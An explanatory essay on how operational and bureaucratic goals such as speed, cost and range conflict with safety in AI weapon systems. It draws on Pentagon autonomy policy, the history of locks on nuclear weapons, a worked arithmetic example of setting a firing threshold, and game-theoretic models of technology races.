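# Operational and bureaucratic goals that conflict with safety in AI weapon systems

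## What counts as safety in an AI weapon, and who decides how much of it there is?

An AI weapon system is a weapon, or software that finds or ranks targets for weapons, whose behaviour depends on automated perception or decision-making. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond to. Machine learning has since brought many drones, and the software staff officers use, into the category. The people who specify, build, test and fire these systems want them to be safe, but they also want speed, hits, on-time delivery and good annual performance ratings. They can pursue some of these aims without affecting safety, but they tend to achieve others by reducing it.

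The US Army's Patriot battery shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer sorts radar tracks into friends and threats, and in automatic mode it can launch without a person approving the shot. Israel's Harpy is a drone with a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects the emissions of an air-defence radar and then dives on the source. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, is software that picks out objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Staff can turn those finds into a ranked list of targets. Software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the decision to a person is called a decision-support system.

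The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) classifies weapons by who picks the target. Under its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further input from an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only particular targets, or a particular group of them, that an operator has chosen. Naming a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as choosing. So a Harpy looking for any radar of a certain kind is autonomous, while a drone whose pilot marks one truck on a screen and lets software steer the last few hundred metres is semi-autonomous.

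Not everyone accepts this sorting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. More specifically, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research warned in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that a definition based on what a weapon does after launch may be too narrow once software shapes targeting advice and strike planning before launch. Maven is a clear example of such software.

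### How a device built to destroy can be safe

Weapons are built to cause harm, so safety in an AI weapon system means freedom from unintended harm to civilians, friendly forces and operators, and from unintended escalation or loss of control. UNIDIR makes a similar distinction. It defines a failure as any loss of intended function, and an accident as a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. Under these definitions, a drone that loses its way and comes down in an empty field has failed but has not caused an accident.

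Military engineers were using a narrower idea of safety long before machine learning. The foreword to *System Safety*, the Department of Defense's 2012 engineering standard, is about protecting personnel from accidental death, injury and occupational illness, and equipment and property from accidental damage, while the department carries out its mission. Directive 3000.09 adds the "unintended engagement", which is force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage only when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Under looser rules of engagement, the same civilian deaths from the same weapon can therefore count as accepted collateral damage instead of unintended engagements.

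People often confuse safety with reliability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. If a drone is required to attack any radar of a certain model and it attacks an ally's, it is reliable by this definition. The fault is in the requirement. Controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, comes closer to safety because it gives a crew some chance of limiting the damage from a bad requirement.

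Safety is also distinct from legality. An air-defense crew that mistakenly shoots down one of its own or an allied aircraft has usually not broken the law of war, but this kind of accident, known as friendly fire, is a clear safety failure. Conversely, a commander who deliberately aims a weapon at a market commits a crime even if the weapon works perfectly and there is no accident. The Pentagon handles safety and legal reviews separately in its documents. Under a September 2026 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on counter-drone weapons, the services may not repeat a weapon safety review unless a material change creates new risk, and lawyers should finish their review within ten days of getting the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth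 issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

That leaves effectiveness, which is the hardest to separate from safety. A weapon that never fires will never hit the wrong target, but it is useless. The Department of Defense directive addresses this in its definition of failure. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk. The Pentagon's working notion of a safe enough weapon therefore already includes the mission. The definition of safety used here excludes deaths that occur when a battery holds its fire and lets a missile through, because the enemy intended that harm. One could object that those deaths should count too, and anyone who sets a firing threshold is trading them against deaths from unintended engagements.

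The directive gives no figure for "acceptable". It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the development of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Long-standing acquisition rules settle who may accept risks, at least for hazards to people, equipment and the environment. A programme manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the executive who runs a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's top acquisition official. These rules require sign-off only for hazards that someone has identified.

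### Goals besides safety

An operational goal is something people want for the fight, such as range, speed, hits or survival under attack. A bureaucratic goal is something they want for an organisation or a career, such as meeting a schedule, keeping to a budget or getting a good rating. Bureaucratic goals can be worthwhile, since money that a programme office saves can buy more interceptors. But they are often expressed as a proxy measure, a number that stands in for what people really want. Days to delivery is a typical example. The counter-drone memo contains many deadlines, but it also sensibly states that delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely.

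A goal is orthogonal to safety when pursuing it neither raises nor lowers safety directly. For example, a quieter motor delays when the enemy hears a drone but doesn't change what the drone attacks, although engineers working on the motor have less time for other work, including safety. A goal is anti-correlated with safety when the steps that serve it tend to lower safety. One example is shortening the time between detection and firing, because the easiest seconds to remove are those an operator spends checking the image.

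Whether a goal conflicts with safety depends on the steps taken to meet it. A manager can meet a delivery date by hiring more engineers or by dropping half the trials, and only the second makes the weapon less safe. Some goals, such as accuracy, can improve safety. A sensor that can tell tanks from buses helps the gunner and protects the bus passengers. This is the strongest support for the White House memorandum's claim that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. The claim is plausible for accuracy, but the same reasoning does not extend to speed.

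### Directive 3000.09 and the Responsible AI principles

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Its other requirements are more concrete. The services must test these weapons realistically, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended must break off or ask for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in and switch functions off.

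Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first three are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among many other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

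The exemptions are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking equipment, though for bases and crewed vehicles the exemption covers only defence against very fast or overwhelming attacks. A Patriot guarding an air base would normally be exempt, but a drone that hunts for its own targets would need both approvals. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the testing, in cases of urgent military need. It is hard to tell how often weapons have gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which Congress's research service said it knew of no weapon that had done so. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

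The directive is under revision. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, the threat and lessons from the war with Iran, Navy Times reported. In a June memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September. The new version was still not public at the end of that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about a Washington Post story. The Pentagon does not appear to have reissued the directive by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

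Congress may settle some of this. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review process into law and require ways to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central collection of data on failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, Liang reports. International pressure is weaker. At UN talks in Geneva in September, Adevărul reports, the United States and Russia got negotiators to delete requirements that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely and that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

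Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for its wider approach to building and using AI, weapons included. It rests on five ethical principles that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and stay answerable for the AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its data sources and methods.
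- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, and engineers build it to detect and avoid unintended consequences.

A 2021 memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, and a 2022 plan broke the tenets into 64 lines of effort. Part of the purpose from early on was to speed adoption, and GAO notes that the 2022 plan presents trust as a way to do this by overcoming hesitancy. The January 2026 AI strategy further changed the meaning of responsible AI. The term had referred to restraints on the Pentagon's own conduct, but it now also includes a demand that companies supply the Pentagon with models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

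Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, described the tenets as a memo and "not a department instruction" in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The principles are more binding for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 makes consistency with them a matter of policy and a condition of both senior reviews. But the directive applies only to weapon systems. Stand-alone software that ranks targets for many different weapons arguably falls outside it, in which case only the memos apply.

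### One drone, from requirement to combat

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches a valley for enemy tanks and dives on the ones it finds. Army staff write a requirement that sets its range, how long it must be able to search, and the share of tanks it must hit. They may or may not include a limit on how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. A programme office then turns the requirement into a contract. The office's manager answers to superiors for cost, schedule and performance, and also has the authority to accept medium and low safety risks.

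The contractor is responsible for what the contract requires. If the contract sets a hit rate for tanks but no limit on false alarms, the contractor can meet it with a drone that also attacks farm machinery. The staff officers, the programme office and the contractor are all designers, in the sense that they specify, buy or build the system.

The model trainer, perhaps at a subcontractor, teaches the software to recognize a tank. The trainer chooses the pictures, decides how to label a burnt-out hull, and sets how heavily a false alarm counts against the model compared with a missed tank. These are safety decisions, even if the people making them don't call them that. But the Department of Defense directive assigns duties to officials, commanders and operators, and those duties would reach a subcontractor's trainer only as contract terms. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for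 AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 makes development teams accountable for code that AI tools write for them and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These rules cover how the software is written, but hardly address whether the training pictures include enough objects that could be mistaken for tanks, such as tractors.

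An integrator, often the main contractor again, joins the model to the camera, the airframe, the warhead and the operator's screen. The integrator typically sets the confidence threshold the software must reach before it treats a shape as a tank, and decides what the drone does when it loses its radio link. The integrator also builds, or fails to build, the clear controls and the means of switching off that the directive demands. It answers to the contractor or the programme office for whether the whole system works.

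Engineering tests show whether the drone meets its specification, and operational tests have ordinary crews use it in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation approves the operational test plans for the largest programmes and any others under that office's oversight, and is accountable for whether the evidence is good enough. Because this drone picks its own targets, the three senior reviewers, not the director, decide whether it goes to war. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a reorganisation that Hegseth ordered in September 2026. It lists one task force for operational testing, training and deployment, which would put the same group in charge of testing a weapon and using it.

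The commander then decides where to send the drone, for how long and under what rules of engagement, and is responsible for following the law of war and using the weapon in line with its design and testing. If the drone was tested in an empty desert and the valley is full of farms, the commander should ask whether those tests still apply, but can do so only if someone passed on the details. The operator launches the drone, watches the screen and can call off an attack if the link holds and there is time. The operator is responsible for taking appropriate care, and the Army must first certify that the crew's training was adequate. Other people have already chosen the drone's training images, confidence setting and search area, so it may still attack a tractor even if the operator follows every rule.

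## When does making a weapon safer cost military performance?

If an engineer sets the confidence threshold on a tank-hunting drone too low, the drone attacks tractors, and if the threshold is too high, the drone flies past tanks. Nuclear war planners have faced a starker version of this problem since the 1950s. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017), Senate testimony by a Duke University scholar of civil-military relations, calls it the always/never dilemma and explains why nobody has solved it. US nuclear weapons must always be ready when the president orders their use, because an enemy who thought it could disable them would have a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authorization, because a single explosion could lead to a much larger war.

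Measures that help meet one of these requirements can undermine the other. If the president gives field commanders permission to fire in advance, an enemy gains less by killing the president, but more people are in a position to fire in confusion or without good reason. Safety devices carry the reverse risk, because if one breaks, the weapon may not work at all. Feaver calls this failing "impotent" as opposed to failing safe. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan concludes that political leaders have asked the military commands "to do the impossible".

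Some safety features cause almost no loss of military performance. American warheads carry sensors that keep them inert until they have gone through the spin, fall and changes in altitude of a real attack. The sensors therefore prevent a warhead from going off if a technician drops it in a hangar, and as long as they work, they don't reduce its performance in a deliberate launch.

### The fight over locks

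In December 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases and found foreign troops guarding and moving American nuclear weapons, few of which had locks. Harold Agnew, a physicist travelling with the delegation, saw German pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with American bombs. One American sentry with a rifle was there to stop them from taking off. The journalist Eric Schlosser tells the story in *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True*, which Common Dreams reprinted in 2014. The Kennedy administration decided to put a coded switch, called a permissive action link, on the arming line of each weapon.

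The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both Kennedy's order and the advice behind it from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner considered whether locks would make the weapons less reliable and judged the mechanism too simple to do so. A weapon would not work if the code never arrived from headquarters, but Wiesner treated that as a problem of communication and management. Any channel that could carry the order to fire could also carry the code. How much the lock reduced readiness therefore depended mostly on who held the code. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as it was before the lock was fitted.

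The armed services resisted the locks. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw "no need for any changes", according to a State Department summary that Schlosser quotes. NATO's weapons got locks in the mid-1960s, but for years the Air Force and Navy kept them off the weapons in their own custody. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on the Minuteman, the Air Force's main land-based missile, until a feasibility report was ready. The services argued that the code might not arrive in an emergency. One Air Force general added that enemy agents who understood the locks could use them to "dud" the entire Minuteman force. That objection deserves more weight than it usually gets, because a device that can disable every missile is also a single point of failure for the whole force. The Joint Chiefs preferred to rely on discipline, a rule that no one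 could use a weapon alone, and a programme to screen out unstable staff.

American missiles and bombers finally got coded switches in the early 1970s. More than one source told Schlosser that the launch code at every Minuteman site was then 00000000, which the Air Force denies. If the story is true, the Air Force installed the switches but went without the protection they were meant to provide. That would fit what Feaver calls the paradox of control, in which tighter restrictions from senior leaders give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that the leaders may not know about.

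Locks also had a military advantage. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, points out in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the Pentagon wanted to station small nuclear weapons near the West German border, where Soviet forces might overrun them in the first days of a war. Locks made this less dangerous, because a captured weapon would be useless without its code. Bellovin also says that the locks had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. That seems too strong for the NATO weapons, because Wiesner's list of possible aims included stopping unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces".

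Better procedures could not remove the trade-off between safety and performance in the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile. In the 1980s, weapons designers and safety experts wanted its W88 warhead to contain a less sensitive explosive, so that an accident would be less likely to scatter plutonium. The Navy overruled them because the safer explosive was heavier and would have forced the missile to carry fewer warheads or fly less far, according to Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), an expert panel found that Cold War programmes had put explosive yield, payload and range first. Official policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", much as Directive 3000.09 now ties acceptable failure to the mission.

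### Setting a threshold

Software that identifies aircraft rarely has evidence as clear as a lock code, which is either right or wrong. A friendly jet and a hostile one can look much alike on radar, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to fire.

Suppose an air-defence battery follows 1,000 aircraft tracks, of which 10 are hostile. At a strict setting, its software catches 80% of the hostile aircraft and wrongly engages 0.1% of the other 990. At a loose setting, it catches 95% but wrongly engages 1%. The battery then gets a new sensor with its own strict setting, which catches 97% and wrongly engages 0.05%, and its own loose setting, which catches 99% and wrongly engages 0.5%.

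| Sensor and setting | Hostile aircraft stopped | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Old sensor, strict | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Old sensor, loose | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| New sensor, strict | 9.7 | 0.5 |
| New sensor, loose | 9.9 | 5.0 |

With the old sensor, loosening the setting stops about 1.5 more hostile aircraft and causes about 9 more wrongful engagements. This trade-off looks much better in percentages than it is, because there are 99 other aircraft for every hostile one. It gets worse as the enemy runs out of aircraft, so a setting that made sense on the first night of a war may be reckless by the third week. If only one track in 1,000 were hostile, the loose setting would stop 0.15 more hostile aircraft on average and still cause about 9 more wrongful engagements.

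At its strict setting, the new sensor improves both safety and performance over the old one. But a commander can also choose the loose setting, at which the battery would stop nearly every hostile aircraft but wrongly engage about five times as many others as it did with the old sensor at its strict setting. Better technology gives people better options, but they can still use the whole improvement to stop more hostile aircraft.

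Where should the threshold be? Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, F the cost of a wrongful engagement and M the cost of a miss, meaning a hostile aircraft that gets through. Firing is a mistake only if the track is not hostile, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Holding fire is a mistake only if the track is hostile, so its expected cost is pM. Firing is the better choice when (1 − p)F < pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and therefore:

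**fire if p > F/(F + M)**

This assumes that every shot hits, that correct decisions have no downside, and that someone can measure both kinds of mistake on one scale. The last assumption is the most open to dispute because it requires assigning a number to the harm of killing a busload of civilians, though every threshold implies such a number.

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a wrongful engagement are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad, perhaps because the aircraft is heading for a crowded barracks. In the invented example, the loose setting on the old sensor adds about 10.4 shots, only 1.5 of them at hostile aircraft. The average p for these extra shots is therefore about 0.14, so the loose setting is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about six times as bad as a wrongful engagement.

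Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad (F = M), but the person who sets the threshold feels only a fifth of F, perhaps because the victims would be foreigners or another unit would get the blame. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2F/(0.2F + M), or about 0.17. Even without malice or a miscalculation, this person will fire at every track between 0.17 and 0.5, while someone who felt all of F would leave those tracks alone.

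The distortion can also work in the opposite direction. An officer whose career would end after a friendly-fire incident, but who would share the blame for a miss with many others, might feel only a fifth of M, which raises the threshold to about 0.83. The higher threshold makes the weapon safer in the sense used here, but people in the barracks may die as a result.

The formula leaves out the option of checking again before firing. Suppose that p is 0.6, the two mistakes are equally bad, and a ten-second check would settle whether the track is hostile. Firing at once has an expected loss of 0.4F. Checking does harm only if the aircraft is hostile and gets through during those ten seconds, so it is the better choice unless more than two-thirds of hostile aircraft would do so. The check adds almost no risk when the target is a slow drone that is still far away, but it may be worthless when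 the target is a missile seconds from impact.

### One fault in many weapons

The rule also works only if p is accurate. If a fault makes the software report 0.95 for a friendly aircraft, any threshold below 0.95 allows the shot. Such faults are plausible in systems that learn from examples. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment in which image classifiers identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

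Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, focused more on how much harm a weapon can do before a person corrects it than on how often it fails. He calls this harm the weapon's damage potential. It depends on the warhead, the kind of target, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene.

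Scharre compares four weapons that home in on radars. All four could have the same sensor, with the same fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The first is HARM, an American missile that crews must launch at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and its sensor covers only a small area, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong target. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, which makes a wrong target more likely. Each Harpy can destroy only one target, but a crew that has launched several may be unable to call them back.

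The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One needs a human controller's approval for each target. The controller might approve a wrong target, but could then stop the drone from attacking another. The last drone needs no approval. Its software is no worse than the HARM's, but it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, possibly across thousands of miles.

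Scharre adds that identical weapons in a fleet run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. People also make mistakes, but thousands of people are very unlikely to all make exactly the same one.

Suppose 1,000 operators each have an independent 1% chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day. There will be about 10 wrongful attacks a day, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 drones share a fault that makes them all attack wrong targets under conditions that occur on one day in 100. The average is still 10 wrongful attacks a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day. A general looking at the average would consider the two forces equally safe, and three months of trials might well not reveal the fault. Scharre gives a real example of a shared fault, though it did not lead to an attack. Eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost their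 onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Testers had not found the problem, although the date line's location was well known.

Scharre's view of people is a little generous, because crews who learn from the same manual and watch the same kind of screen can share bad habits. His own account of uncritical trust among Patriot crews before the 2003 shootdowns of allied aircraft suggests as much. UNIDIR also warns that automation can add to operators' mental workload and make it hard for them to understand what a system is doing. Shared software has the advantage that engineers can fix every weapon with one update, but they have to find the fault first, and an update can't help a drone that is already in the air and out of contact. These objections don't undermine the central point that a person who approves each attack has a chance to prevent a second mistake,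 even after failing to prevent the first.

### Which goals conflict with safety

Low unit cost mostly competes with safety for resources. A cheaper airframe doesn't make a drone more likely to attack the wrong target, and the savings could pay for more testing, though they often go elsewhere. The 1990 nuclear panel found that work to bring old warheads up to modern safety standards had moved slowly because producing new weapons took priority within a limited budget. The conflict is direct when designers save money by leaving out a second sensor or a reliable radio. Low cost also lets armies buy more weapons that run the same software, so any fault in that software could do more damage.

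Whether longer range conflicts with safety depends on the system. If a crew picks a missile's target, a longer flight needs more fuel and a lighter load, which conflicts with safety only if a safety feature adds weight, as with the Trident explosive. If a weapon searches for its own target, a longer flight gives it more time to pick the wrong one, so range works against safety unless someone limits the search area. Longer sensor range usually supports safety, because a crew that detects an aircraft sooner has more time to check what it is.

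Keeping information from the enemy supports safety, because an enemy who learns how the software reacts can trick it more easily. But secrecy harms safety when it hides information from the people who are supposed to manage the risk. Blair (2014), a former Minuteman launch officer reviewing Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, writes that secrecy and misleading accounts left even presidents and defense secretaries unaware of how great the dangers were. Much of this conflict is avoidable, because an army can keep its targeting software secret from an enemy while showing the test failures to its own safety officials.

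Operating without a radio link conflicts with safety more than any of these. If a drone breaks off its attack whenever it loses contact, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and it has failed "impotent" in Feaver's sense. If it carries on, nobody can stop it from making a mistake. Spending more on radios can reduce this conflict. Scharre notes that a drone needs relatively little bandwidth to send a picture of a target and receive approval, and the person approving it could be in a nearby aircraft. But where jamming blocks even short-range links, a commander has to choose between a weapon that may break off its attack and one that nobody can call back.

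A faster weapon can be more or less safe, depending on how the time is saved. Cutting the operator's check of the image saves seconds but reduces safety, whereas a faster radar or computer gives the crew more time for that check. Feaver thinks systems that give leaders more time to decide are some of the wisest investments in nuclear command, even when they are expensive.

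## Does rivalry between states justify fielding AI weapons sooner?

Testing a weapon properly can take months or years, and a rival may make use of that time. The argument for fielding AI weapons sooner rests on the assumption that other countries will field them whatever the United States does. If they do, fielding them late would lead to more deaths and might lose the United States a war. Engineers also find faults fastest once troops are using a weapon against a real enemy. On this view, the Pentagon should accept some technical risk to get weapons into the field earlier.

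Pete Hegseth made this case to defence executives and officials at the National War College on 7 November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*. Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the Pentagon buys something that costs too much or doesn't work. Operational risk is the chance that forces lose people or battles, for instance because they lack what they need. He preferred an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands today to a perfect one stuck in testing, and warned that adversaries were "moving fast".

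Hegseth called early and frequent testing essential at certain stages. But programmes would have rapid fielding dates, ceilings on unit cost and reasonable standards of mission effectiveness, and all other attributes "must remain tradable", according to Rev's transcript. Those attributes include safety, unless someone counts it as part of mission effectiveness.

Hegseth's formula is flawed because acquisition risk doesn't always stay with the buyer. The Pentagon loses money and time if it pays for a drone that never flies, but a drone that attacks tractors because nobody tested it near farms creates operational risk for troops and civilians. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, agrees with Hegseth on the main point, arguing that falling behind is now a far greater danger than overspending. It also warns that the reforms will fail if they undermine the testing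 that checks whether new weapons work.

### The armoured trucks that came late

Hegseth's model of speed was the MRAP, a heavy truck that protects its passengers from mines and roadside bombs, and it is probably the best historical support for the case for speed. GAO told a House panel that improvised bombs had caused about 75% of casualties in combat operations in Iraq and Afghanistan by July 2008. Marine commanders in Iraq had urgently requested blast-resistant vehicles in 2005, and the Marine Corps had turned them down. A civilian Marine Corps official concluded in an internal study that the refusal had left hundreds of Marines dead or injured, according to an Associated Press story in the Honolulu Advertiser.

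In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made mine-resistant trucks (MRAPs) the Pentagon's top buying priority. They went from decision to production in less than a year, the first major military purchase to do so since the Second World War, according to Defense News' *30 Years*. Manufacturers kept improving the design after the first trucks were in use. They had delivered 9,121 by May 2008, and the Pentagon finished nearly all the testing about two months later, according to GAO findings reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Defense acquisitions rapid acquisition of MRAP vehicles*. The number of lives the trucks saved is disputed. Gates said thousands but added that nobody could work out the number, and *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reports that the Pentagon has reduced its own estimate.

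Fielding equipment late can kill people. But a bureaucratic goal caused this delay, not cautious testers who wanted more trials. According to the internal study, cost was a driving factor in the Marine Corps' refusal of the trucks, and officials saw them as a financial threat to lighter vehicles that were still years away. Gates overrode their objections.

The trucks also differ from AI weapons in whom a fault endangers. An armoured truck doesn't choose targets, so a bad design mostly endangers the people inside, who will complain about it. If a drone mistakes a farmer's tractor for a tank, the farmer may have no way to report the error to the engineers. The MRAP is a good precedent for funding protective equipment quickly, including, to a fair extent, interceptors that defend a base against drones. It is a much weaker precedent for shortening the trials of a weapon that searches for targets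 over farmland.

Supporters of fielding AI weapons sooner can also cite the 1991 Gulf War, but it is evidence for having better technology than the enemy and provides little evidence about whether to rush it. Precision weapons, stealth aircraft and new sensors helped a coalition win the ground war in 100 hours. The United States had developed those weapons during the 1970s and 1980s, according to *On optimism about new military technologies*.

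### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can erode safety even when everyone involved is rational. The paper is about powerful future AI, but its model applies to any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever develops it first.

Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these odds.

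A working technology is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and all have settled on the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the cut gains it εes/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

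**s = μ/(en)**, or 1 if that is smaller

Take two states with μ = 1 and e = 1. Each chooses s = 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Each state wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. But a state that took full precautions alone would win only one race in eight, for an expected payoff of 0.125. Supporters of speed are therefore right that restraint by one side can leave it worse off, but both states would do better if both took full precautions.

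With five states, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Each state expects to win only one time in five, so it loses little by making its victories more dangerous. If two states are half as hostile (e = 0.5), both take full precautions.

The risk also depends on what each state knows. A state that knows only its own ability will cut safety if it is weak. With two states and e = 1, one that knows its ability is 0.2 sets its safety at 0.1. If the states also know each other's abilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It benefits from this only if s − Δ is more than the (1 − e)s it would get by letting the leader win, so the leader can keep its safety no higher than Δ/e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster.

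The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five states, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two states, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two states, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when competitors know neither their own abilities nor their rivals'. Compared with knowing only their own, knowing their rivals' abilities as well reduces the risk in the third row, where enmity is lower, but increases it in the last row, where enmity is at its maximum and differences in ability matter more.

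### Luck, laggards and shared accidents

In that model, the competitor with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race decisive if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. When a race is not very decisive, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states take more precautions, and openness about abilities is safer than secrecy. Openness is more dangerous only in highly decisive races between bitter rivals.

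They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, which describes AI weapons better, since both sides field them. Each side's precautions then protect against only part of the danger, so each has less reason to take them. In the example with two fully hostile states, if both contribute equally to the danger, their formula gives a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and a 75% risk of disaster.

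*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can wait until they understand a technology better before using it. A state that is far behind usually waits, because it would probably lose even if it cut corners. The more dangerous laggard is hostile and only moderately behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the model is right, a bigger American lead does not always make the world safer. Making a risky technology somewhat safer can also tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have held back, which can cancel or reverse the safety benefit. Similarly, a commander may use a better sensor to justify a looser firing threshold.

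Joint restraint is possible in some models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies, rather than states, whose technology becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of safety research. In this model, evenly matched companies pause if they are only slightly past the safe level and race if they are far beyond it. Hidden capabilities make this kind of restraint harder to sustain, according to the review of earlier models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

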